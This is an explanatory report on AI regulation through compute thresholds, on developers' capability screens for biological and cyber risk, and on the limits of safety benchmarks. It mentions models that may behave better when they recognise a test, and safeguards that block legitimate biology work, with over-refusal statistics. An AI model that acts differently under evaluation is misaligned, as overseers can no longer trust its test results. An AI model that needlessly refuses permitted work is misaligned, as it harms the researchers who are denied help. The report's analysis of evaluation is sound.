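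Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses this method to put its larger model at 4.6 × 10^23 operations. If every chip had run at top speed throughout, the total would have been only 7.1 × 10^23. A small developer can use this kind of upper limit to show that its model is far below the threshold, even if the exact figure is uncertain.

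Outsiders have to guess more, because many developers don't publish the details. The research organisation Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30.

### Where the figures came from

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Neither the EU nor the US explained why it chose its number, according to *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn.

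Erben and colleagues think that 10^25 was probably meant to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. That fits Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the American threshold of 10^26 arbitrary and points out that even the largest models at the time fell short of it. The first model that Epoch AI puts above that threshold is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order that set it. So apparently no model released while the order was in force crossed its main threshold, though the order also covered planned training and could have given officials some warning.

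Training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $10 million, and training one with 10^26 costs about $104 million, according to Clark's estimates in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* Clark assumed a chip that performs 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 3.5 million chip-hours, or $7 million, which Clark raised to about $10 million to allow for failed runs. Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

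### What the laws cover now

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025 for these models | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million a year for the strictest duties | $500 million a year for the main duties |
| Who can change the figures | European Commission | State legislature | State legislature |

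In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A much lower threshold, 10^23, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, a status that carries lighter documentation duties, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. California imposes some transparency duties on every developer whose model exceeds 10^26, but only those with revenue above $500 million must publish a company-wide safety framework.

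The scope of New York's law changed as it developed. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a version that covered models costing more than $100 million in compute, as well as smaller models distilled from them, meaning trained on their output. The revenue figure in the table comes from *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers.

A revenue threshold exempts companies that could not easily afford to comply, but revenue is a poor indicator of risk. A start-up with nothing yet to sell could spend $300 million of its investors' money on a training run well above 10^26 operations and have no duty to publish a framework. California's legislature acknowledged in the law itself that smaller companies' models may also pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may be needed.

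Compute thresholds have also spread to investment restrictions. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has banned certain investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems were trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if trained mainly on biological data.

### Contesting the result

The EU's figure creates only a presumption of systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. According to the European Commission's guide *Article 52*, a developer can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and a designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence. The law therefore provides a way to review both models the threshold wrongly includes and models it wrongly misses, unlike most of the tests in earlier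 sections.

The timing makes this difficult for the developer. The Act requires notification within two weeks of the developer knowing that it will cross the threshold. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that the Act assumes developers know in advance because they have to reserve the computers. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be confident of its total training compute only days or weeks before training starts. The model doesn't exist at that point, so the developer can compare the planned model with older ones but can't test it.

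In California, the compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer can't get a model above it exempted by arguing that the model is harmless. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition by 1 January 2027, but changing it would take legislation. In the EU, the Commission can update the threshold without new legislation. Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

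### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of using compute as a threshold. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. They want regulators to use it as a screening test should be used, only to decide which models to examine. Regulators would choose safety measures after examining those models.

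Training compute is useful as a legal threshold because models trained with more of it make fewer errors on average, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Particular abilities are harder to predict. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when their scores jumped. If dangerous abilities can appear in the same way, regulators have reason to examine every unusually large model, including those whose developers expect no trouble.

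Other measures, such as a model's abilities or its number of users, track risk more closely than training compute does, but nobody can test abilities before training or count users before release. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can verify compute without seeing a developer's secrets. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies already keep billing records that would help with verification. Software has also recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their activity. Chips that securely count their own operations would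 take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common.

As an easier check, Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This would catch some false reports, but it would also flag developers that had found a more efficient way to train.

### A fixed number and improving methods

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker published a prominent critique that questioned whether compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, the AI developer where Hooker then worked, makes a similar case. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role of thresholds in existing rules, which is to filter models for closer examination. This answers the objection that compute measures risk poorly, since a filter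 can tolerate many errors if someone examines the models it catches. The objection about obsolescence remains, because nobody examines a dangerous model that the filter misses unless the law provides another way to catch it.

Obsolescence is a matter of arithmetic. The Institute for Law & AI's article cites research finding that better algorithms do as much for language models as doubling the compute every nine months. Three years contain four such periods, so a developer could match the ability of an older 10^25 model with

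10^25 ÷ 2^4 ≈ 6 × 10^23 operations

If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, they become 64 times as large over the same three years. A regulator who wants to catch only the leading models would then need to raise the threshold by a factor of 64, while one who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of ability would need to lower it by a factor of 16.

The EU Act favours the second aim, because it focuses on abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues agree, partly because regulators can examine only so many models. But a model that could help somebody build a weapon remains as much of a concern after a better model appears, unless society has meanwhile improved its defences. Erben and colleagues think that can happen, but a count of operations doesn't measure it.

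CERRE (2025), a European research centre on regulation, objects that the threshold also abandons technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on a particular technical method.

### Reasoning training

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90–99% of training compute. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, since later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. But the EU counts all stages, including the generation of artificial training data.

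Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 article that even a full count of training compute is becoming misleading, because some operations now add far more ability than others. One example is reasoning training, which rewards a model for solving problems step by step. OpenAI has not published the compute figures for o1, but the model was probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute. It scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, though some of that gain came from the extra computation o1 used when answering.

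R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a clearer example. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reasoning training. This training used about a fifth as much compute as training the base model, DeepSeek-V3. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3's training at 3 × 10^24 operations, so the total was about 3.6 × 10^24, just over a third of the EU's threshold.

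Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", creates another gap. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute. Rules that count only the student's training leave out the much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher. The version of New York's law that covered distilled models would have addressed this directly.

A model can also become more capable after training, when a company connects it to a web browser or lets it spend longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing threshold accounts for this.

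Google DeepMind trains models that the EU regulates, so its writers have a stake in the rules. Even so, they expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the most expensive models, and they suggest that regulators keep using compute but combine it with tests of ability.

### How many models will cross the lines?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the total compute that developers will use each year, then divides it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. The table shows the paper's median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

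| Models released by | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. The forecast was 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so the mid-2025 count is close to what it implied. No similar count seems to exist for 2026, but another Epoch AI forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 across its scenarios. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

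Kumar and Manning checked that their method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this was an easy test to pass because they had fitted the method to data from those years. Their totals are also not a count of regulated models, since they include, for example, models available only outside the EU and leave out companies that modify someone else's model.

Even so, an office that planned for a few dozen models may face well over a hundred. One solution is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 new models a year to use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run, with no clear upward trend. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could not plan for such a threshold, and that a leading company could shift it for everyone by choosing when to reveal a large training run.

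### Models on the wrong side of the line

Nobody can calculate the threshold's sensitivity or specificity, because there is no full examination that establishes which models pose a systemic risk. People can only point to possible false positives and false negatives.

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known candidate for a false pass. It was close to the state of the art in August 2025, with less than a third of the 10^25 training operations that trigger the EU's presumption of systemic risk. *An International Agreement* proposes banning training above 10^24 operations, a limit deliberately set slightly below the compute used for such models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o4-mini, probably fall below 10^25 too.

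A specialised model can also be a false pass, because the EU applies the same compute threshold to protein models and chatbots. ESM3, which generates proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, which is below that threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway. Biden's order would have covered a model of this size under its separate threshold for biological data. Whether ESM3 is dangerous enough to justify designation is still disputed.

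The likely false alarms are models that barely exceed the threshold and were never among the leaders for long. Epoch AI puts Inflection-2 at 1.0 × 10^25, and both Mistral Large and Metabrain, a model from the oil company Aramco, at 1.1 × 10^25. The last two figures are rough enough that either model might be below the threshold. Erben and colleagues also expect 10^25 to capture many models from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. A false alarm creates paperwork and testing for the developer and takes up officials' time. Missing a risky model could be much more serious, which favors a low threshold as long as the regulator has the staff to deal with the extra models.

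### Do developers train to stay under the line?

There seems to be no documented case of a developer limiting its training to avoid a threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn raise the possibility only as a scenario, and worry that it would leave models less reliable than they could have been. Heim and Koessler think the tactic has little appeal because cutting compute usually produces a weaker model.

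A model just below the threshold is not evidence that its developer was avoiding the law. Meta used 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train one version of Llama 3 but far more than the threshold of 10^25 for the largest version, so it was probably not trying to avoid the law. Developers also have commercial reasons to save compute.

When English hospitals avoided breaching the four-hour limit, it showed up as a spike in departures just before four hours. A similar spike in models just below 10^25 FLOP would be almost impossible to detect without the developers' own records. If Epoch AI's estimate for a model is 8 × 10^24 FLOP and could be wrong by a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.7 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25, which is a range that includes the threshold.

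Companies may find it easier to avoid the threshold through the counting rules than by training less. Suppose a company trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 operations each, for a total of 9 × 10^25, and merges them into one. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, because this is practical and they see no evidence that developers would merge models to hide compute. Under that rule, the merged model counts as 9 × 10^24 operations, so the presumption doesn't apply.

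## What do quick AI safety checks measure, and what does a pass decide?

A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, but not to find out what those models can do. Developers use two kinds of quick test for that. A capability screen checks for a dangerous ability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. A safety benchmark scores a model's behaviour on a fixed set of prompts or tasks, for example by counting how many harmful requests it refuses. A capability screen would flag a model that could explain a dangerous procedure but always refuses to, while the same model would score well on a safety benchmark.

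A capability screen flags any model that reaches a cutoff score and passes the rest. Until 2025, leading developers could rule out the most serious risks largely because their models scored low. Their best models now reach the cutoff on many screens, so whether developers can rule out those risks depends mostly on expert judgement.

### From a cheap test to an expert study

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a framework listing abilities that call for stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to medical screening. OpenAI first runs "scalable evaluations", automated tests with a cutoff chosen in advance. A model that reaches the cutoff may then get a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from the model. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's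 leaders.

Google DeepMind's framework uses "early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold set below the critical level, the point of real concern. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level, and responded to the alert by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

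Anthropic's 2024 policy began with a step that took even less work. A new model needed a full assessment only if it was notably more capable than one already tested, which Anthropic judged partly by training compute. The company changed its approach in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card (the developer's report on its tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, the new policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

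In these designs a pass can end the investigation, so the quick test needs very high sensitivity. Nobody can measure that sensitivity directly, because doing so would require a set of models already known to be dangerous. A low cutoff, like Google DeepMind's alert threshold, is a reasonable substitute for measuring it if the developer has the capacity to study every model the test flags.

### Biological weapons in the system cards of late 2026

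Anthropic distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological ability. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher level, CB-2, if it could replace the few experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

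Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports five kinds of automated test:

| Test | Level | Cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87, flagged |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | The experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58, flagged |
| Designing DNA fragments that get past suppliers' security checks | CB-1 | All five criteria for all ten pathogens | All five for one pathogen, passed |
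| Analysing and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Better than three quarters of 57 human participants | Flagged |
| Predicting which modified virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a standard protein model | Flagged |

Anthropic concluded that the model may have reached CB-1, and applied the safeguards for that level, which include software that blocks dangerous requests. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, despite the flags on both CB-2 tests. It calls each of those tests "necessary but insufficient", meaning that a model that can design new weapons should do well on them, but a model that can't might also do well. A flag is therefore only a reason to look more closely.

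For the closer look, experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4. Reviewers found errors of scale and guesses presented as figures, and said the model kept proposing the same design however they prompted it. Its answers also tended to be reassuring about practical obstacles until people challenged them. Anthropic considered a model with such weaknesses to fall short of CB-2.

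Another exercise was more favourable to the model. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. The graders couldn't reliably tell those teams' plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the teams that had one on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests the model can make up for some missing expertise, although the specialists noticed a technical trade-off that it had not mentioned.

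A single rater can change the overall result of a panel this small, as the chemists' ratings show. Expert study is the more thorough of the two stages, but it doesn't provide a settled diagnosis like the interviews researchers used to check the PHQ-9. An outside organisation's tests supported Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research, but Anthropic reports no comparable outside review of its CB-2 decision.

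Anthropic reached the same decision twice more that autumn. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026), published on 22 September, reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and treats the new model as CB-1 but not CB-2. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on its system card, quotes results from a new exercise with human teams. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2.

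Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic did not make clear how high the numbers would have had to be to change it. The automated tests have published cutoffs, which would be awkward for a developer to move after seeing a result. Expert judgement takes much more into account, but outsiders can't check it against a number fixed in advance. A developer can also change the definition of the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy. Critics had complained that an earlier revision treated the scarcity of top experts as the only obstacle that counts, however much a model helps with other obstacles.

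These decisions determine who can use a model and for what. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The safeguards also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks on an earlier Fable model by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

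### When the best models all reach the cutoff

A test is saturated when the relevant models all score near its maximum, or all reach its cutoff, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Saturation first affected release decisions in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. It had not established that the model was dangerous, but it could no longer rule out the need for those safeguards, as it had done for earlier models. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution against biological risks with ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

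The virology test is saturated as a screen, so flagging another model adds little information. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* describes the test as 322 questions about laboratory problems, many with images, and lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, more than double the experts' average. By September 2026, the three Claude models that Anthropic compared scored 55%, 58% and 59%. With a cutoff at 22%, the test flags all of these models.

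The test also doesn't rank these models reliably. When Anthropic updated the software that runs it, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, so the two models swapped places. Anthropic doesn't regard the changes as meaningful. With 322 questions, a score near 58% has a typical sampling error of almost 3 points, about the size of these changes.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the problem with a simple model of how much each question helps to distinguish between leading systems:

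discriminating power = φ(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is largest when a question's difficulty matches the ability of the best models, and it falls as the gap between them grows. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become, for instance because it appeared in training data. An exposure of 0.5 halves the question's value.

Suppose a benchmark has 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, and two models answer all the easy questions correctly. If one also gets 3 hard questions right and the other gets 7, they score 93% and 97%. The scores look close, but the second model solved more than twice as many hard questions, which are the only ones that distinguish the two models.

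A benchmark's owner can replace the easy questions, but Esposito and Zhang argue that this becomes more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write hard enough questions. They assume this in their formal model rather than derive it. They support the assumption with data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a platform for expert work. The data show that scarce expertise is paid more, but not how much a good safety test would cost.

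Anthropic has dropped some saturated tests altogether. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of its automated tests of AI research, so the company did not run them on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic instead considered three kinds of evidence:

- Its own researchers used the model in their daily work and judged that it was not close to replacing them.
- A combined index of test scores put the model on roughly the same trend as other recent Claude models.
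- Internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of the company's research for a sustained period. Many of these measures are redacted from the public report.

This is richer evidence than a test score, but it is harder for outsiders to check and still has to be compared with a cutoff. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's cutoff is a sustained factor of 2, and Mowshowitz thinks the company should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having crossed it. The estimate spans the cutoff, so it can't settle the matter alone, and much depends on whether someone has to prove that the model crossed the cutoff or that it didn't.

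OpenAI was more cautious about cybersecurity. Its model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyber ability, so the test could not measure how far the model's ability extended beyond it. Before the release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* had explained that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out a Critical level of ability, the highest in its framework. OpenAI (2026) then classified Astra as its first model to reach that level. The company still released the model, but planned to limit its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first.

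A developer can also discount a flag because the test is saturated. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model plans and runs a simulated campaign to influence public opinion. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. Both reasons are sound, but if a low score would have counted as reassuring and a high score counts as inconclusive, the test can only support release. A developer has to replace a saturated test or treat its flags as real until it does.

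The DNA test was the only one of the five kinds of automated biology test that Mythos 5.1 passed, but Anthropic plans to drop it. The automatic grading may reject workable designs and accept some that would not produce a functioning virus, so the company has little confidence that this reassuring score reflects real-world ability.

### How AILuminate turns answers into a grade

Safety benchmarks score how a model responds to harmful requests. Most give a percentage, but AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, gives a grade. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, suicide, hate speech and privacy. MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts and kept half hidden for official tests, so that developers could not train their models on them.

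The system under test receives each hidden prompt as a single message. A group of AI models then checks each answer against MLCommons' written standard, and the share of answers that violate it determines the grade. The top grade has a fixed cutoff, while the others depend on a reference rate taken from the best-performing small models that anyone can download.

| Grade | Violating answers | If the reference rate is 2% |
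|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% | Fewer than 12 in 12,000 |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | Fewer than 120 |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference rate | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference rate | 360 to 720 |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate | More than 720 |

The last column is an invented example. Systems with 130 and 350 violating answers get the same grade, but one with 110 gets a higher grade. The middle grades also depend on how the reference models perform. If the reference models' rate of violating answers falls from 2% to 1%, a system that gives 110 violating answers drops from "very good" to "good", though its behaviour hasn't changed.

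In the first round, Claude models were graded "very good", OpenAI's GPT-4o "good", and OLMo, a research model not designed with safety in mind, "poor". No system earned the top grade. Developers can use the results to compare their systems with others, and MLCommons also intends them for companies choosing which system to buy. A buyer can understand "very good" more easily than a violation rate of 0.8%, but may also take it as a judgement of the whole product. When MLCommons published an early version of the benchmark in 2024, its researchers warned that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

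A model that refused every prompt would score well on a test that counted only harmful answers, so a developer also needs to count needless refusals. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a benchmark that counts both. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best systems on the benchmark refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts by combining the model's own refusals with separate safeguards.

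These figures work like the sensitivity and specificity of a screening test, with the model doing the screening. Suppose it receives a million biology requests, of which 1,000 are high-risk:

- It refuses 660 of the high-risk requests and answers 340.
- It also refuses 1% of the 999,000 safe requests, or 9,990.

The safeguard answers 99% of safe requests, but only about 6% of its refusals are justified. This is one reason safeguards that look accurate on a benchmark can annoy so many biologists. But developers can reduce both kinds of error at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra gives fewer unsafe answers and refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol.

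A benchmark score also depends on what the developer tested. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better when Anthropic tested it on its public website, where every conversation begins with safety instructions, than when it tested the model without them. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on some tasks without the additional safeguards it uses in production. Testing a model without these safeguards helps find weaknesses, but customers need results for the whole product.

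### What a clean pass can prove

Suppose a model answers 1,000 harmful prompts without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^1,000

At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean pass is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for p gives about 0.003, or 0.3%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

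A failure rate of 0.3% means up to 30,000 failures in 10 million requests of the same kind. The table shows how likely models with different failure rates are to get a clean pass.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 1,000 prompts | Expected failures in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 100,000 |
| 0.3% | 5% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1,000 |

A clean pass is therefore strong evidence that a model fails less than once in 100 requests, but weak evidence that it fails less than once in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million requests, a developer would need to run about 3 million prompts without a failure.

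Many benchmarks contain less information than their size suggests, because their prompts are variations on a few themes. Suppose the 1,000 prompts consist of 50 scenarios with 20 wordings each, and a model that handles one wording of a scenario handles all 20. The developer then has only 50 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to almost 6%. Errors by an automatic judge weaken the result further. If the judge misses a class of harmful answers, a clean pass provides no evidence about that class.

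The calculation also assumes that nobody tries again. At a failure rate of 0.3%, and if attempts are independent, someone who sends 231 versions of a harmful request has an even chance of getting at least one answer. A determined attacker can automate this, while an ordinary user will usually give up after one or two refusals. A rate that is reassuring about accidental harm can therefore still be alarming when the concern is deliberate misuse.

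The prompts have to resemble real use as well. A benchmark might contain equal numbers of prompts about self-harm and hate speech, though people ask about them at different rates. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using refusal rates from one benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts, and such requests make up 0.05% of conversations, so it would answer about 110 of them in 10 million conversations. It refused 95.1% of hate and toxicity prompts, which make up 0.14% of conversations, so it would answer about 690. The model answers hate and toxicity prompts roughly twice as often as self-harm prompts, but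 the expected number of answered requests is about six times as high because such requests are also more common.

The correction helps a developer decide where to work first. It still counts every answer as a failure, even though a sympathetic answer to somebody in distress may be better than a refusal. The people in WildChat were also using a different chatbot, and a new model's users may ask for different things. A developer with records of its own users' requests could make a much better estimate.

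### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Yu and colleagues compared 210 safety benchmarks with practice in safety engineering, where risk depends on both how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. Of the 210, 170 use predefined prompts to test only for known problems, and another 33 search for new examples of problems that researchers already anticipate. Only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

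Most benchmarks also treat all failures alike. In 166 of them, or 79%, the main or only result is the proportion of answers in one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless. On these benchmarks, a model that makes ten rude remarks can score worse than one that gives a single usable set of instructions for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

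These counts record what designers left out but don't measure how much the omissions matter. A pass–fail benchmark of known problems could still predict which models will cause harm in use, just as Flesch's formula predicted fairly well which passages readers would find hard. Yu and colleagues didn't compare benchmark scores with records of actual harm, and few such records exist. For someone reading a score, their most useful finding may be that only 34% of the benchmarks specify which risks they don't cover. The makers of the PHQ-9 told clinicians what to check besides the score, but a company choosing a chatbot often has no such guidance.

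*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a broader review, came to similar conclusions. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Many benchmarks lacked a clear, agreed definition of the concept they were testing, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without those, as with the virology scores, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects better behaviour or chance. The review covered benchmarks of all kinds, so the 16% isn't an estimate for safety benchmarks in particular.

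In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested whether some safety scores mostly measure how capable a model is. They combined dozens of models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. Then they calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

Safety benchmarks varied widely in how their scores correlated with general capability. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8. Benchmarks of social bias and of ruthless behaviour in text-based games had weak or negative correlations. More capable models predictably scored higher on a test of hazardous knowledge, where a higher score is worse for safety.

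A safety benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful. A model that knows more medicine may give safer medical advice, and patients benefit whatever the reason. But a developer can't cite a better TruthfulQA score as evidence of safety work if training a larger model would have raised it anyway. The developer would have to show that the new model does better than others of similar capability. Some other safety benchmarks correlate only weakly with capability, which shows that they measure something general progress doesn't bring.

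Scores can also mislead because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an Anthropic experiment that found modest effects on some kinds of behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, adding more prompts won't correct the error, and the 0.3% limit applies only to its behaviour in tests.

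### One input among several

Developers reply that nobody relies on a quick check alone. Anthropic describes its automated biology tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging its most capable models, and adds expert red teaming and exercises with human teams. OpenAI used both test results and expert assessments when it classified Astra.

The reply is convincing when a test has flagged a model, because experts then examine that model more closely. It is less convincing when a low score means no further study. Anthropic's policy, for example, lets the company skip expensive work, such as trials with human participants, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the company expects the results to make no difference. That is a sensible use of scarce experts, but decisions about those models then depend more on the cheaper tests.

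Adding checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each catch 80% of dangerous models, together they miss fewer than 1%. If they fail for the same reason, they could miss 20%, as many as a single check would. The biology assessment of Mythos 5.1 had a shared weakness of this kind. Its red teaming and automated CB-1 tests both relied largely on an earlier version of the model without the usual safety training, and that version still occasionally refused tasks or did worse than it could have. Anthropic thinks this didn't significantly affect its conclusions, but acknowledges that differences between the red-teamed version and the final model modestly reduced its confidence.

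## Are quick AI safety checks becoming official standards?

The main American and European laws on advanced AI require developers to assess their models or publish how they do so, but none appears to name a particular safety test or set a pass mark. China has official pass marks, and the US government has a secret benchmark for models' hacking ability. Pressure for fixed tests is also growing elsewhere, partly because AI companies have promised to hire auditors before anyone has agreed what the auditors should check.

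### What the laws require

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No official European standard for these evaluations seems to exist yet, so developers can follow a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. The code mentions several kinds of evaluation, including question sets, red teaming and trials with human participants, but developers choose which to use. They also define their own risk levels and decide which to accept.

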